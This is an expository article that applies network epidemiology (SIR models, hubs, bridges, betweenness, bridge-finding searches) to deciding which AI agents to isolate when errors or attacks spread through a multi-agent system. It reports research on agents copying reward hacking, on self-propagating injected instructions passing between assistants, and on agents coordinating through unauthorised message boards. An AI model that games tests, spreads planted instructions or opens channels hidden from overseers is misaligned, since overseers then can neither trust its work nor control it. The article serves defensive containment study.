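# Bridges or hubs: which agents to isolate when something harmful spreads through a network of AI agents

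## Contact networks, hubs, bridges and the question for AI agents

Network epidemiology studies how infections spread through the particular contacts between members of a population. Older models assumed that any two people were equally likely to meet. Network models start from a map of who meets whom, and researchers use them to compare ways of using a small supply of vaccine. Some researchers now apply the same methods to AI agents, meaning AI models that act over many steps and exchange messages, files or results with others. Errors, forbidden shortcuts and hostile instructions can pass from one agent to the next, and an operator who wants to stop them has to decide which agents to isolate first.

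### How an infection spreads on a network

A contact network maps who can pass something to whom, with people or agents as nodes and possible transmissions as links. The kinds of contact that count as links depend on the disease. *EpiFire*, a paper on simulation software of the same name, counts prolonged closeness, shared food and virus that survives on objects as links for influenza.

In the susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model, a susceptible node can catch the infection, an infected node can pass it on, and a recovered node can do neither. Salathé and Jones (2010), in *Dynamics and Control of Diseases in Networks with Community Structure*, ran the model in daily steps. A susceptible person with i infected contacts caught the disease that day with probability 1 − exp(−βi), where β is the transmission rate. With β at 0.06, the daily risk was about 6% with one infected contact and about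 16% with three. Each infected person recovered with probability 0.2 a day, so an infection lasted five days on average.

The reproduction number, R₀, is the number of new infections that one case causes in a population where everyone else is still susceptible. Above 1 an outbreak can grow, and below 1 it dies out. The average number of contacts is not enough to work it out. In a randomly wired network,

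R₀ ≈ T × (⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1)

where T is the probability that the infection crosses a given link, ⟨k⟩ is the mean number of links per node and ⟨k²⟩ is the mean of that number squared. The square enters because infections arrive along links, and people with many links stand at the end of more of them. Suppose T is 0.1. If everyone has 10 contacts, R₀ is 0.9 and the outbreak fizzles. If half the population has 2 contacts and the other half has 18, the mean is still 10, but R₀ is about 1.5.

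### Hubs, communities and bridges

That arithmetic is the argument for vaccinating well-connected people. A node's degree is its number of links, and a hub is a node with an unusually high degree.

Degree counts a node's links but not where they go. A community is a set of nodes with many links among themselves and few to the rest, such as a household or a university department. Strictly, a bridge is a link whose loss splits a network in two, but *Bridges in social networks* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) notes that the term is also used more loosely to cover nodes. The looser sense is more useful here because vaccines go to nodes, so a bridge will mean a node whose links join different communities, whatever its degree.

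For example, two offices might each have a manager and nine colleagues. The manager deals with all nine, who sit in a circle and otherwise talk only to the neighbour on either side. One courier visits a colleague in each office. The managers are the hubs, with degree 9. The courier has degree 2, the lowest of anyone, but is the only link between the offices.

Betweenness is a score that picks out the courier. For every pair of other nodes, take the shortest paths between them, find the share that runs through the node in question, and add up the shares:

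B(i) = Σ σₛₜ(i) / σₛₜ

Here σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths between nodes s and t, σₛₜ(i) is the number of those that pass through i, and the sum runs over all pairs. Every shortest path between people in different offices passes through the courier. There are 100 such pairs, so the courier's betweenness is 100. Each manager's is 77.5.

Modularity, written Q, measures how sharply a whole network divides into communities. Cherifi, Palla and colleagues (2019), in *On community structure in complex networks*, give it as a sum over communities:

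Q = Σᵣ [ mᵣ/m − (κᵣ/2m)² ]

The term mᵣ/m is the share of all links that lie inside community r. The term κᵣ/2m is the share of all link ends attached to its members, and its square is the share of links that would fall inside the community if the ends were paired at random. A Q of 0 means the network is no more divided than it would be by chance. The two offices score about 0.47 if the courier counts as a member of one of them, which is close to the maximum of 0.5 for two equal communities. Ten equal communities could reach 0.9, so scores from networks with different numbers of communities are not directly comparable.

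### What a small budget forces

The budget is the number or share of nodes or links that someone can remove, protect or seed. With a large enough budget, the choice of targets hardly matters. In a well-mixed population, vaccinating a share of 1 − 1/R₀ can eliminate a disease, which is two thirds of people when R₀ is 3, but there is seldom that much vaccine early in an outbreak.

Suppose the two offices have a single dose. If the manager of the first office gets it, an infection there has fewer routes, but it can still travel round the circle and out through the courier. If the courier gets it, the second office is safe from an infection that starts in the first, but the first office has no protection from it. The better choice depends on whether outbreaks tend to leave the place where they begin. The manager's dose does more good if most outbreaks die out after a case or two, but if they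 usually sweep through an office, the courier's dose saves ten people. Real networks have many bridges, and the hubs are often bridges too, but Salathé and Jones found that with few doses and strongly separated communities, choosing people by betweenness left fewer infected than choosing them by degree.

A budget can go to quarantine as well as vaccination. Immunisation is done before the infection arrives and leaves a node unable to catch it or pass it on. Quarantine cuts off a node or a group after someone knows or suspects it has been exposed. *Statistical physics of vaccination* (Wang, Bauch and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes "case isolation", for people who are already infectious, from "quarantine", for people who may be. Both depend on someone noticing the infection or exposure in time. Where people become infectious before they show symptoms, measures aimed at those with symptoms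 generally fail.

Cutting links is a different problem from removing nodes. It leaves every node working and stops only the traffic between some of them. The courier, for example, could keep serving one office and stay away from the other. In *Network Topology Evaluation and Dismantling*, a survey of ways to break networks apart, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that attacks on links achieve less for the same resources when some nodes have far more links than others.

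Placing seeds means choosing the nodes where a spread begins, and what spreads may be a remedy. *Complex Contagions* (Guilbeault, Becker and Centola, 2017) describes a trial in Malawi in which researchers trained chosen villagers in pit planting, a technique that can raise maize yields in dry areas, so that others would take it up. An attacker who wants to spread something harmful also has to choose where to start.

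### AI agents as a contact network

A multi-agent system can be described in the same notation. In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat each agent as a node made up of a language model, a role, a memory and tools, and each message channel as a link. These links have a direction, unlike those in Salathé and Jones's simulations. For example, a planner in a software project might hand tasks to six coding agents, which save their work to a common repository. A reviewer then reads the work and reports back. The planner is a hub, and the reviewer is a bridge if it also serves a second project. The repository is a shared channel, meaning a file, memory, board or server through which agents influence one another without direct messages.

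In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) track sessions instead of models, because the same model can be compromised in one session and clean in another at the same time. They also distinguish the paths along which something could travel from actual contacts, which occur when a recipient takes in what another session produced. A diagram of a deployment usually shows only the intended paths, which may differ from both the possible paths and the actual contacts.

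"Infection" can mean at least three things here, one of which is a false belief. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, track one checkable false claim and classify each agent by its messages, without guessing what it believes. An agent is exposed when it has received the claim, infectious when it asserts, uses or forwards the claim as true, and corrected when it explicitly rejects it. A corrected agent becomes susceptible again if it loses the correction from its record, so recovery can be much less durable than immunity to measles.

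A rule violation spreads differently, because agents can copy it from an example without passing on any fixed piece of text. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty and told them not to write code just to pass it. Agents that did so anyway counted as cheating. In the network trials, each of 256 agents saw the latest code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. In one of Vaid's experiments, every agent that cheated wrote original code.

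The closest thing to a virus is a self-propagating instruction, which is text that leads the agent reading it to do something harmful and pass the text on. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), assistants infected one another through the artefacts they created, and the three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 agents directly. Zhou and colleagues distinguish attacking agents, which an adversary controls, from infected agents, which began as ordinary members of the system. Infected agents can keep spreading harm after an operator has isolated every attacker.

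Wu and colleagues also apply the reproduction number, R₀, to AI agents. In a system of similar agents, it is the number of hand-offs a compromised session makes before it recovers or someone contains it, multiplied by the probability that a recipient complies. Five hand-offs and a probability of 0.3 give an R₀ of 1.5. The effect of extra links on R₀ is less obvious than it is for influenza. Niu and colleagues proved that extra links raise it if each link carries a fixed amount of exposure. If each sender instead divides a fixed total among its recipients, and all recipients are equally susceptible, the number of links does not affect whether an error starts to multiply. An agent with fifty contacts is therefore a hub in the epidemiologist's sense if it broadcasts to all of them, but it may not be if it writes to one at a time.

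The number of exposures an agent needs also matters. In a simple contagion, one exposure can be enough, and each further exposure only adds another chance. Most infectious diseases spread this way, and links between distant groups speed them up. In a complex contagion, adoption usually needs exposure from several neighbours, often because the thing spreading is demanding, unfamiliar or doubtful. A single bridge then spreads little, because the node on the far side is exposed to only one source. The two types can be distinguished by the adoption curve, which gives the probability that an agent adopts something as a function of how many neighbours already have. Which type applies to AI agents seems to depend on what is spreading. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a curve typical of complex contagion, while a single accepted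 cheat was enough for most agents in several of the models that Vaid tested.

### The question, and what the analogy assumes

Something harmful is spreading through a system of AI agents, or soon may be, and the operator can isolate only a few agents or cut only a few links. Should the operator isolate the agents that connect groups (bridges) or the agents with the most contacts (hubs)? A map of the agents' contacts can also help show where planting a warning or an attack would have the most effect. Applying the epidemiologists' answer to agents requires four assumptions.

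One requirement for ranking agents by their network position is a known and stable map of their contacts. Salathé and Jones concede that for people the relevant contact network is generally unknown. Operators of agents may have message logs, which are a better start. The map must also be stable because, as *Active querying approach to epidemic source detection on contact networks* explains, what can spread depends on the order of contacts. If A meets B before B meets C, an infection can get from A to C, but it cannot if B meets C first. Agents that a system creates for one task and deletes an hour later have no lasting position to rank.

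The analogy also assumes that carriers are passive, like hosts in the SIR model, who do nothing about the outbreak. Even people react, and Wang and colleagues point to a vaccine scare in northern Nigeria in 2003–2004 that arguably delayed the eradication of polio by a decade. Agents can refuse what they receive, correct it or warn others. They can also open new routes, and Wu and colleagues cite reports of OpenAI agents coordinating through unauthorised message boards.

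Transmission must occur only along the mapped links. This assumption fails if agents share a channel missing from the map, or if their behavior has a common cause. Copies of one model with the same flawed instructions may all go wrong in the same way without any contact, which looks like an outbreak to an observer. In Vaid's teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty. Agents working alone cheated less, and Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Isolating agents from one another would not have prevented this first-round cheating.

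The final assumption is that every removal carries the same penalty. Ren, Gleinig and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized Network Dismantling*, dropped this assumption and set each node's penalty to its number of links. On one online social network, a leading algorithm removed only 5% of the nodes but 40% of the links, and removing nodes at random broke up the network slightly more for the same penalty. For agents, the penalty is lost work, because the links that carry errors also carry the answers agents use to check one another. In an illustrative calculation by Niu and colleagues, where each agent alone is right 65% of the time, an agent needs to hear from 16 others before a majority vote is right 90% of the time. Isolating a planner may halt a whole project while isolating a reviewer delays one hand-off, and ranking agents by degree or betweenness doesn't account for this difference.

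## When protecting bridges beats protecting hubs: the founding simulations

Suppose a company runs 23 AI agents, connected like the two offices and their courier. Each of the two groups has a hub that exchanges messages with all ten members of a ring. Agent X acts as the courier and has one contact in each ring. Each hub has degree 10, and X has degree 2.

Betweenness again puts them in the opposite order. X scores 121, one for each of the 11 × 11 pairs of agents in different groups. A hub scores 102, with 30 from pairs within its own ring and 72 from paths between its ring and the 12 agents outside its group. The two ring agents that talk to X score 120.5 each, almost as much as X, because everything that leaves their group goes through them.

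Suppose that a harmful instruction gets into one agent and that every contact transmits it. If the operator has already isolated a hub, the instruction still reaches all 22 remaining agents, because the ring still connects the hub's group and X links that group to the other. Isolating both hubs leaves the other 21 agents connected. If the operator has isolated X instead, the instruction reaches only 11 agents. Isolating one of X's two contacts works nearly as well, splitting the remaining agents into sets of 12 and 10.

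If only one contact in ten transmits, removing a hub becomes better than removing X because it leaves the other agents with fewer contacts, an average of 2.9 each instead of 3.6. The manager was the better choice in the two offices for the same reason.

### Salathé and Jones's networks

Real communities usually have many links between them, so no single removal can cut a community off. Salathé and Jones tested whether bridges are still the better targets in that case. They built each network from 50 communities of 40 people and gave everyone eight contacts within their own community, in a "small-world" pattern where most links join near neighbours and a few are shortcuts. They then added 2,000 links between randomly chosen people in different communities. The resulting network had 10,000 links, one in five of them between communities, with an average of 10 contacts per person and a modularity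 of about 0.76.

They made the communities more separate by turning links between communities into links within them. At each step they picked a random link between two communities and chose one of the two communities. They then moved the link's other end to a random member of the chosen community. The average number of contacts stayed at 10 and the variation around it hardly changed, so differences between outbreaks had to come from the community structure. With 50 equal communities Q cannot exceed 0.98, and a Q of 0.9 means that roughly 8% of links still run between communities.

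The separation changed the epidemics even before anyone was immune. At a Q of about 0.76, infections spread quickly through the whole population. At about 0.9, they tended to move through the communities almost one after another, so large epidemics lasted longer and had fewer new cases at a time. More outbreaks also died out locally than at the lower Q.

To compare targeting methods, Salathé and Jones immunised a set share of the population before each outbreak, then infected one random person among the rest and ran the SIR model until nobody was infectious. In most simulations they set the reproduction number near 3, roughly that of a flu-like illness. They ran every combination of network, coverage and method 2,000 times and compared the average number of people infected.

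At low coverage, targeting by betweenness began to outperform targeting by degree as the communities became more separate. In less divided networks the two scores agreed more closely, so both methods chose many of the same people. Salathé and Jones showed the difference as a colour map over modularity and coverage, and left differences of less than 0.1% of the population (two people) blank. Their results are therefore better evidence about which method works better than about how many infections it prevents.

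The way the networks were built helps explain why the scores diverged. In the starting networks, everyone has eight contacts within their own community, so the people with the highest degree are those with the most contacts in other communities. Choosing people by degree therefore also finds bridges. Each rewiring step gives someone an extra contact within their own community. After enough of these steps, a high degree may only mean that a person has many contacts there.

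The same recipe produces almost no hubs. At the start, only about one person in twenty has 13 or more contacts, and the average is 10. The variation in degree raises R₀ by about 2%, compared with two-thirds in the earlier example where half the population had 18 contacts and half had 2. Salathé and Jones therefore compared bridges with people only slightly better connected than average. A planner that sends tasks to every coding agent in a large project is a much more extreme hub than anyone in these simulations. The result could plausibly still hold in networks with real hubs, because hubs may hold their own community together without linking it to others, as Masuda (2009) points out in *Immunization of networks with community structure*. But the ranking of targets sometimes differs in studies with other network types, budgets and timing.

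### Routes that shortest paths miss

Random-walk centrality did best overall in Salathé and Jones's simulations, ahead of both degree and betweenness. It counts every route between two nodes and gives shorter routes more weight.

Newman introduced the score in *A measure of betweenness centrality based on random walks*. It is based on messages that start at a node s and move to a random neighbour at each step until they reach a node t. A node's score is the net number of times such messages pass through it, averaged over all pairs of start and end nodes. Trips in opposite directions cancel out, so messages that merely go back and forth through a node add nothing to its score.

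Newman proved that an electrical circuit gives the same answer. Put one unit of resistance on every link, feed one unit of current in at s and take it out at t. The flow through any other node i is

Iᵢ = ½ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ |Vᵢ − Vⱼ|

where Aᵢⱼ is 1 if nodes i and j share a link and 0 if they do not, and V is the voltage at a node. Current flows along all the available routes, but more of it takes the short ones.

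The difference matters when two communities are connected by an indirect route as well as a direct one. One of Newman's examples has two groups of five nodes, with every node linked to all the others in its group. Node A in one group is linked directly to node B in the other, and a further node, C, is linked to both A and B. No shortest path between the groups goes through C, because the direct link is shorter. Ordinary betweenness therefore gives C a score of 0.200, the same as a group member with no links outside its group. The random-walk score is 0.333 for C and 0.269 for such a member. An infection doesn't have to take the shortest path, so it can easily go through C, and if an operator cuts the link between A and B, C is the only connection left between the groups.

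Salathé and Jones also tested the methods on five networks built from real Facebook friendships at American universities. They kept a friendship only if the two people lived in the same dormitory, or studied the same subject in the same year. They assumed these pairs were likely to meet often enough to infect each other. They then kept only the largest connected part of each network.

| University | People | Links | Average contacts | Q |
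|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 620 | 7,255 | 23 | 0.788 |
| Princeton | 5,112 | 28,684 | 11 | 0.753 |
| Georgetown | 7,651 | 79,799 | 21 | 0.662 |
| Oklahoma | 10,386 | 163,225 | 31 | 0.914 |
| North Carolina | 13,081 | 88,266 | 13 | 0.812 |

Random-walk centrality again did best overall, and it beat degree by the most at low coverage. This supports the main result on networks that nobody designed to have bridges. The support is not fully independent, though, because keeping only friendships within a dormitory or a class removed many of the links between those groups and probably made the networks more divided. The epidemics on these real friendship networks were still simulated.

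### Finding targets without a map

Public health workers can find a person's degree by asking how many contacts they have, but calculating betweenness or random-walk centrality requires a full map of the network, which they usually lack. *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, by Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, proposes a method that doesn't need the map, called acquaintance immunisation. Health workers pick a random person, ask them to name a random contact, and immunise that contact.

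Acquaintance immunisation tends to find hubs because more people can name someone who has many contacts. In a randomly wired network, a person's chance of being selected is proportional to their number of contacts. The effect is largest in scale-free networks, where most nodes have few links and a handful have very many. Cohen and colleagues calculated that stopping an epidemic in many such networks requires immunising nearly everyone if people are chosen at random, but only about 25% if they are chosen as acquaintances. In a stricter version, a person is immunised only after n different picks have named them, which lowers the required share further but takes more questions. Cohen and colleagues also expected less cheating than from asking people how many contacts they have, since nobody can nominate themselves.

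The method is bad at finding a bridge like X. In the 23-agent network, one round has a 14% chance of selecting a given hub and a 2% chance of selecting X. Picking one of the 23 agents at random would select X 4% of the time. Only two agents can name X, and each has three other contacts it could name instead.

Salathé and Jones designed a local method to find such nodes, which they called the community bridge finder. It relies on the fact that people in the same community tend to share contacts. The procedure has five steps:

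1. Start at a random node and walk from neighbour to neighbour, never returning to a node already on the walk.
2. From the third node onwards, check whether the current node has links to any earlier node on the walk besides the one just before it. If it has, the walk is probably still inside one community, so continue.
3. If it has none, the walk may have just left a community. Mark the previous node as a possible bridge.
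4. Pick two other random neighbours of the current node and check whether they have links to earlier nodes on the walk. If either does, drop the candidate and continue walking.
5. If neither does, immunise the candidate, forget the walk and start again from a new random node.

In the 23-agent network, a walk might go from a ring agent to the neighbour that talks to X, and then to X. X has no link to the first agent, and X's only other contact is in the other group and has no links back. The method therefore isolates the ring agent next to X, which leaves sets of 12 and 10. A walk that starts at that ring agent and goes through X to the other group isolates X. If a walk stays inside one group, the second check usually prevents a mistake. For example, a walk from one side of the ring through the hub to the other side makes the hub look like a bridge, but the next agents along the ring also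 link to the hub, so the method drops the hub.

The checks are essential because, as the review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) notes, a plain random walk visits nodes in proportion to their degree, so immunising the nodes it visits is about as effective as acquaintance immunisation. Salathé and Jones also added two rules to stop the search from going on forever. The method stores only the last ten nodes of a walk, and it immunises any node that its walks have visited twice. *An Efficient Immunization Strategy for Community Networks* (Gong, Tang and colleagues, 2013) points out that the second rule also selects some hubs. The bridge finder's success therefore can't be credited entirely to protecting bridges.

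On the generated networks, the bridge finder left fewer people infected than basic acquaintance immunisation for most combinations of coverage and modularity. Across all the networks, it was mostly better, often about equal and rarely worse. The version that requires two nominations performed more like the bridge finder, but at coverages below 30% it had to visit more nodes to find its targets. The basic version was faster than both but less effective.

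The bridge finder did particularly well at Oklahoma, which Salathé and Jones took as a sign that it suits strongly divided networks. That is weak evidence, because how divided Oklahoma looks compared with the other universities depends on how the network is built and measured. Gong and colleagues also made networks from the five universities' Facebook data, but with more links and a different way of finding communities. They measured a Q of 0.774 at Oklahoma, lower than at Princeton or Georgetown.

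Salathé and Jones found that even the best local methods performed much worse than those that use a full map. An operator with complete message logs can calculate centrality scores directly, and so has little reason to use random walks. The choice is less clear if the logs are incomplete. *Immunization strategies in networks with missing data* reports that acquaintance immunisation outperforms targeting by degree or betweenness once enough of the network is missing.

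Once an outbreak has begun, the infections help identify who matters to its spread. *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (2026) describes work by Kojaku and colleagues on backward contact tracing, which looks for the person who infected a known case. This method favours hubs even more strongly than acquaintance immunisation does, because the chance of reaching someone rises roughly with the square of their degree. In simulations on a network of 567 people from a Copenhagen study, it cut the epidemic's peak by about 50%, compared with about 15% in the control group.

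### Why separate communities help only up to a point

Acquaintance immunisation did slightly better than the bridge finder in the most divided networks that Salathé and Jones generated. Outbreaks in those networks rarely left the community where they began, so protecting the bridges did little to contain them. Acquaintance immunisation still helped because it protected some well-connected people in each community.

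The community-level reproduction number, R*, helps explain both the advantage of bridges and its disappearance. It is the number of other communities that one infected community goes on to infect, when all the others are still untouched. Ball, Pellis and Trapman (2014), in *Reproduction numbers for epidemic models with households and other social structures II*, give it for households as

R* = μ_G × (1 + μ_H)

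Here 1 + μ_H is the average number of cases in one household's outbreak, including the first, and μ_G is the average number of infections that each case causes elsewhere. The same calculation works for larger communities, with the number of cases per community outbreak multiplied by the number of infections each case causes outside the community.

Suppose an outbreak in a community of 40 infects 36 people on average, and each of them infects 0.1 people in other communities. R* is then 3.6. If the operator prevents a share c of the infections between communities, R* falls to 3.6 × (1 − c), which is below 1 only if c is more than 72%. Protecting bridges mainly reduces these infections, while protecting hubs with no outside contacts reduces cases within the community. Protecting such hubs alone would stop the spread between communities only if it cut the average local outbreak from 36 cases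 to fewer than 10.

A 72% cut may not take many doses. Salathé and Jones put the chance that an infection crosses a given link at about 0.3. At that rate, 0.1 exports per case corresponds to about 330 links between communities in their networks, or a Q of about 0.95. Most people would have no contacts outside their community, and immunising fewer than one person in ten could cut enough of the links if those people were well chosen. Random vaccination would need to cover far more people. Ball and colleagues show that even the usual share of 1 − 1/R₀ is generally not enough when infections also spread within households.

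The same arithmetic gives a very different answer for the starting networks. With 2,000 links between communities and 36 cases per local outbreak, R* would be more than 20, and stopping the spread would mean cutting over 95% of exports. Almost everyone has some outside contact, so a small budget can't cut nearly that many or confine the epidemic, though protecting the best-connected bridges may still slow it.

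At the other extreme, suppose each case exports only 0.01 infections. R* is then 0.36, and an outbreak reaches about 1.6 communities on average, including the first. Even protecting every bridge perfectly would not prevent the 36 cases in the first community. In Salathé and Jones's networks, R* would drop below 1 at a Q of about 0.97. These figures are rough because they assume the same local outbreak at every level of modularity, but they fit what Gong and colleagues found with Q between 0.95 and 0.97. In their simulations, outbreaks mostly stayed in one community. The bridge finder and acquaintance immunisation, which both protect some hubs, did better than a method that concentrated more on links between communities.

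The calculation also depends on whether an exported infection starts an outbreak. *Invasion threshold in heterogeneous metapopulation networks* (Colizza and Vespignani, 2008) modelled travel between whole populations, such as cities, and used the standard result that a single imported case fails to start an outbreak with probability 1/R₀. If the local R₀ is 3, a third of single imports fail. The 36 cases in the example are an average over all introductions, including those that fail. If 36 were the average for only the introductions that start an outbreak, R* would be 2.4, and cutting 58% of exports would be enough.

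Communities can be hubs too. Colizza and Vespignani's formula for R* contains the factor ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1, which also appears in the formula for R₀ on a network. In R*, k is the number of links a population has to other populations, so a few very well-connected populations make it easier for an infection to spread everywhere. They estimated that, with realistic figures for modern transport, even a tenfold reduction in travel would not bring R* below 1. An operator whose agent groups all report to one central group could have the same problem, and might have to cut most of the traffic through that group before seeing much benefit.

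Local outbreaks must also end for separation to work. *Epidemic modeling in metapopulation systems with heterogeneous coupling pattern* (2007) contrasts the SIR model with one in which people become susceptible again after they recover. In the SIR model, an outbreak can end before anyone carries it elsewhere, even if R₀ is above 1. In the second model, the infection persists locally and eventually spreads elsewhere. Agents that lose a correction from their record and become susceptible to the same false claim again are closer to the second model. For them, protecting a bridge could be worthwhile even when almost nothing crosses it in a given week.

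Salathé and Jones warned that their measure of modularity did not explicitly account for overlapping communities, such as a person's household and workplace. *Optimal Strategies to Contain and Prevent the Spread of Diseases* (Rao, Patwardhan and Radicchi, 2026) studied a related case, with two layers of contacts among the same people. When both layers had the same communities, making them more separate reduced outbreaks. When the two layers had unrelated communities, separating them made almost no difference, because people apart in one layer could meet in the other. The study did not test protecting bridges, but operators face a similar problem. If agents send messages within separate groups but share files across them, a list of bridges based on messages alone will miss many of the agents that connect the groups.

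## What changes the ranking: network type, budget, timing and repeated exposure

Salathé and Jones's generated networks had almost no hubs, whereas many real networks have extreme ones. Artime, Grassia and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* that removing the best-connected nodes does little more damage than removing nodes at random if all nodes have similar numbers of links. But if a few hubs have very many links, removing them breaks the network apart quickly, while random removals seldom hit them. Isolating hubs is therefore a much stronger alternative to isolating bridges in a network with hubs.

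### Bridges in networks with real hubs

Masuda compared the two on networks of both types. He measured fragmentation, the size of the largest group of nodes still connected after the removals, but did not simulate an infection. That size is the most nodes a single case could infect if every contact transmitted.

His method ranks nodes on a map of the communities:

1. Divide the network into communities and count the links between each pair.
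2. Give each community an importance score u, which is high if it has many links to other important communities.
3. Score every node, remove the one with the highest score, and recalculate.

In a large community K, the score of node k is approximately

2u_K × Σ d_kI u_I

where d_kI is the number of links from node k to community I, and the sum runs over all the other communities. Contacts inside the node's own community add nothing. A node scores well if it links an important community to other important ones.

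On a scale-free network of 5,000 nodes with no real communities, the method only matched a ranking by degree, and recalculating degree after each removal worked better. Masuda then built a network of 25 communities in which nodes had an average of eight contacts inside their community and one outside. On this network, his method clearly beat an earlier score that favours nodes with well-connected neighbours. Like degree, that score does not distinguish local hubs from bridges. The results were much the same for 100 communities that each had their own hubs, so the advantage of bridges does not depend on hubs being absent.

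The method also did well on three of four real networks: citations between physics papers, exchanges of encryption keys, and web pages. It failed to beat degree on the fourth, a network of email contacts, even though that network had a modularity (Q) of 0.73. Masuda rewired each network at random while keeping every node's degree, and the rewired email networks still had a Q of 0.52. The citation network had a lower Q than the email network, 0.52, but its rewired versions had a Q of only 0.15. An operator should therefore compare an agent network's Q with that of rewired copies before relying on its communities.

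The results also depend on how the network is divided into communities. One algorithm split the citation network into 143 communities and another into 681. With the coarser division, removing about 24% of the nodes separated all the communities, but the largest community was still a sizeable part of the network. The finer division gave the best result of any method on that network.

### Bridge hubs

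Bridges differ in how many communities they connect and how many links they have to them. Gong and colleagues use the term "bridge hub" for a bridge with many links to other communities. They designed a search for such nodes that, like Salathé and Jones's bridge finder, needs no map:

1. Start at a random node and walk from neighbour to neighbour without revisiting anyone. Keep a list of the nodes visited and all their contacts, called the friendship circle.
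2. From the third node onwards, look for contacts of the current node that are outside the circle and have no links into it, apart from their link to the current node.
3. If there are none, add the current node's contacts to the circle and continue. Give up after 20 steps.
4. If there are some, immunise the current node and one of these outsiders, chosen at random. Then start a new walk.

The current node is probably a bridge, and the outsider is likely to be a bridge hub for the same reason that acquaintance immunisation finds hubs. In the 23-agent network, a walk along the ring to the agent that talks to X would lead to isolating both that agent and X. Isolating either one would separate the groups, so isolating the second adds little.

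Gong and colleagues compared the search with the bridge finder and acquaintance immunisation. The search left fewer people infected on most of the generated networks, except the most divided ones. It also did better in most tests on the five university networks, which ranged from 647 to 15,425 people, and at low coverage it visited fewer nodes to find its targets. Adding or deleting links at random made little difference to its performance.

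The exceptions were Oklahoma and North Carolina at low coverage, where the older bridge finder did better. Gong and colleagues point out that well-connected students there tend to be friends with one another, and that the bridge finder also immunises some hubs. So the method that concentrates most on links between communities isn't always best when the budget is small. The study did not include rankings that use a full map of the network, so it can't show whether bridge hubs are better targets than the nodes with the highest betweenness.

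### An apparent reversal

Gupta, Singh and Cherifi (2014) seem to find the opposite of the founding result in *Community-based Immunization Strategies for Epidemic Control*. They ranked nodes by the number of contacts inside their community minus the number outside, and also by the reverse. The first ranking, which seems to favor community hubs, did better when communities were strong, while the second, which seems to favor bridges, did better when communities were weak.

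The way the networks were built probably explains this. A standard generator gave a few nodes very high degrees, up to 180 against an average of 10. A mixing parameter, μ, sets the share of links that leave a community. *Immunization of networks with non-overlapping community structure* (Ghalmane, El Hassouni and Cherifi, 2018) describes μ as applying to each node, so every node has roughly the same share of outside contacts.

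Suppose μ is 0.3, the value that Gupta and colleagues used for strong communities. A node with 100 contacts has about 70 inside its community and 30 outside, so its inside-minus-outside score is 40. A node with 10 contacts scores 4. This ranking selects the nodes with the most contacts overall, which are also the biggest bridges. The outside-minus-inside ranking gives the same two nodes −40 and −4, so it selects the least connected nodes in the network. When μ is 0.7, the signs reverse, so the outside-minus-inside ranking selects the hubs. At 0.5, both scores are close to zero for every node, and Gupta and colleagues found that neither ranking worked well.

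The winner in each case was probably just a ranking by degree. Two simpler rankings, one by inside contacts alone and one by outside contacts alone, performed almost as well as degree and betweenness calculated from the full map. This would be expected if all four select mostly the same nodes. The study provides little evidence about whether to protect hubs or bridges, because they are barely distinguishable in its networks.

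Other differences from the founding simulations also reduced the value of bridges. Even the "strong" communities sent 30% of their links outside, compared with 20% in the least divided network that Salathé and Jones generated. Gupta and colleagues infected a random share of the nodes at the start, so the disease could begin in many communities at once. They also gave each community doses in proportion to its size. Budget is a less likely explanation, since the results they highlight are for large budgets. At the lower infection rate, the best methods stopped the epidemic after immunising 30% of nodes, while the bridge finder needed 50%.

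Ghalmane and colleagues used the same generator but started each outbreak from one random node. Their networks had 15,000 nodes, an average degree of 7 and a maximum of 122. With μ at 0.1, betweenness did slightly better than degree at every coverage level. Results were mixed at 0.4, with betweenness a little ahead, and degree did better at 0.7. These findings agree with those of Salathé and Jones and come from networks with real hubs and a simulated infection, though betweenness had only a small advantage.

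They also proposed three new rankings. One counts the other communities in which a node has a contact. It is the purest test of bridges, and it was the best of the three at a μ of 0.4. Another, "Community Hub-Bridge", adds a hub term (the node's inside contacts multiplied by the size of its community) to a bridge term (its outside contacts multiplied by the number of communities they reach). It did best at a μ of 0.1, but despite its name it mostly measures hubs. For example, in a community of 300, a node with 18 contacts inside and one in each of two other communities gets 5,400 for its hub term and 4 for its bridge term.

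The third ranking, best at 0.7, multiplies the hub term by the community's average share of outside contacts and the bridge term by one minus that share. With a 10% share, the same node's hub term would be 540 and its bridge term 3.6, so the ranking would still favour hubs, although Ghalmane and colleagues say it favours bridges when communities are strong.

Pure bridge targeting was therefore best only at medium separation, which fits the earlier calculation of R*. Ghalmane and colleagues report the same pattern on six real networks, but their figures for the four university networks are hard to reconcile. They report a modularity of 0.914 and a μ of 0.441 for Oklahoma, although modularity cannot exceed the share of links inside communities, so the results from the generated networks are more reliable.

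### Ranking once or after every removal

A ranking goes out of date as soon as someone acts on it. Hu and colleagues describe how a node that is central in the original network can become irrelevant after a few removals, so following a fixed list wastes part of the budget.

In the 23-agent network, X and its two contacts have the highest betweenness, but all three get their scores from the same route, which closes when the operator isolates X. Each contact's score then falls from 120.5 to 0.5, and the two hubs, now at 30 each, rank highest. An operator who can isolate three agents would choose X and its contacts from the original ranking, but X and both hubs after recalculating. Both choices leave two separate groups of ten agents, but those agents have 3.4 contacts on average with the original ranking and only 2 with the recalculated one.

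In *NETBREAKER*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by running 30 methods on 184 real networks and one synthetic one, ranging in size from 14 nodes to 1.69 million. They recorded the share of nodes each method removed before the largest connected group contained no more than 10% of the original network. The table gives each method's median across the networks it finished.

| Ranking | Nodes removed | Networks finished |
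|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.3% | 100% |
| Degree, calculated once | 20.0% | 100% |
| Degree, recalculated | 16.1% | 100% |
| Betweenness, calculated once | 23.4% | 87% |
| Betweenness, recalculated | 10.3% | 67% |

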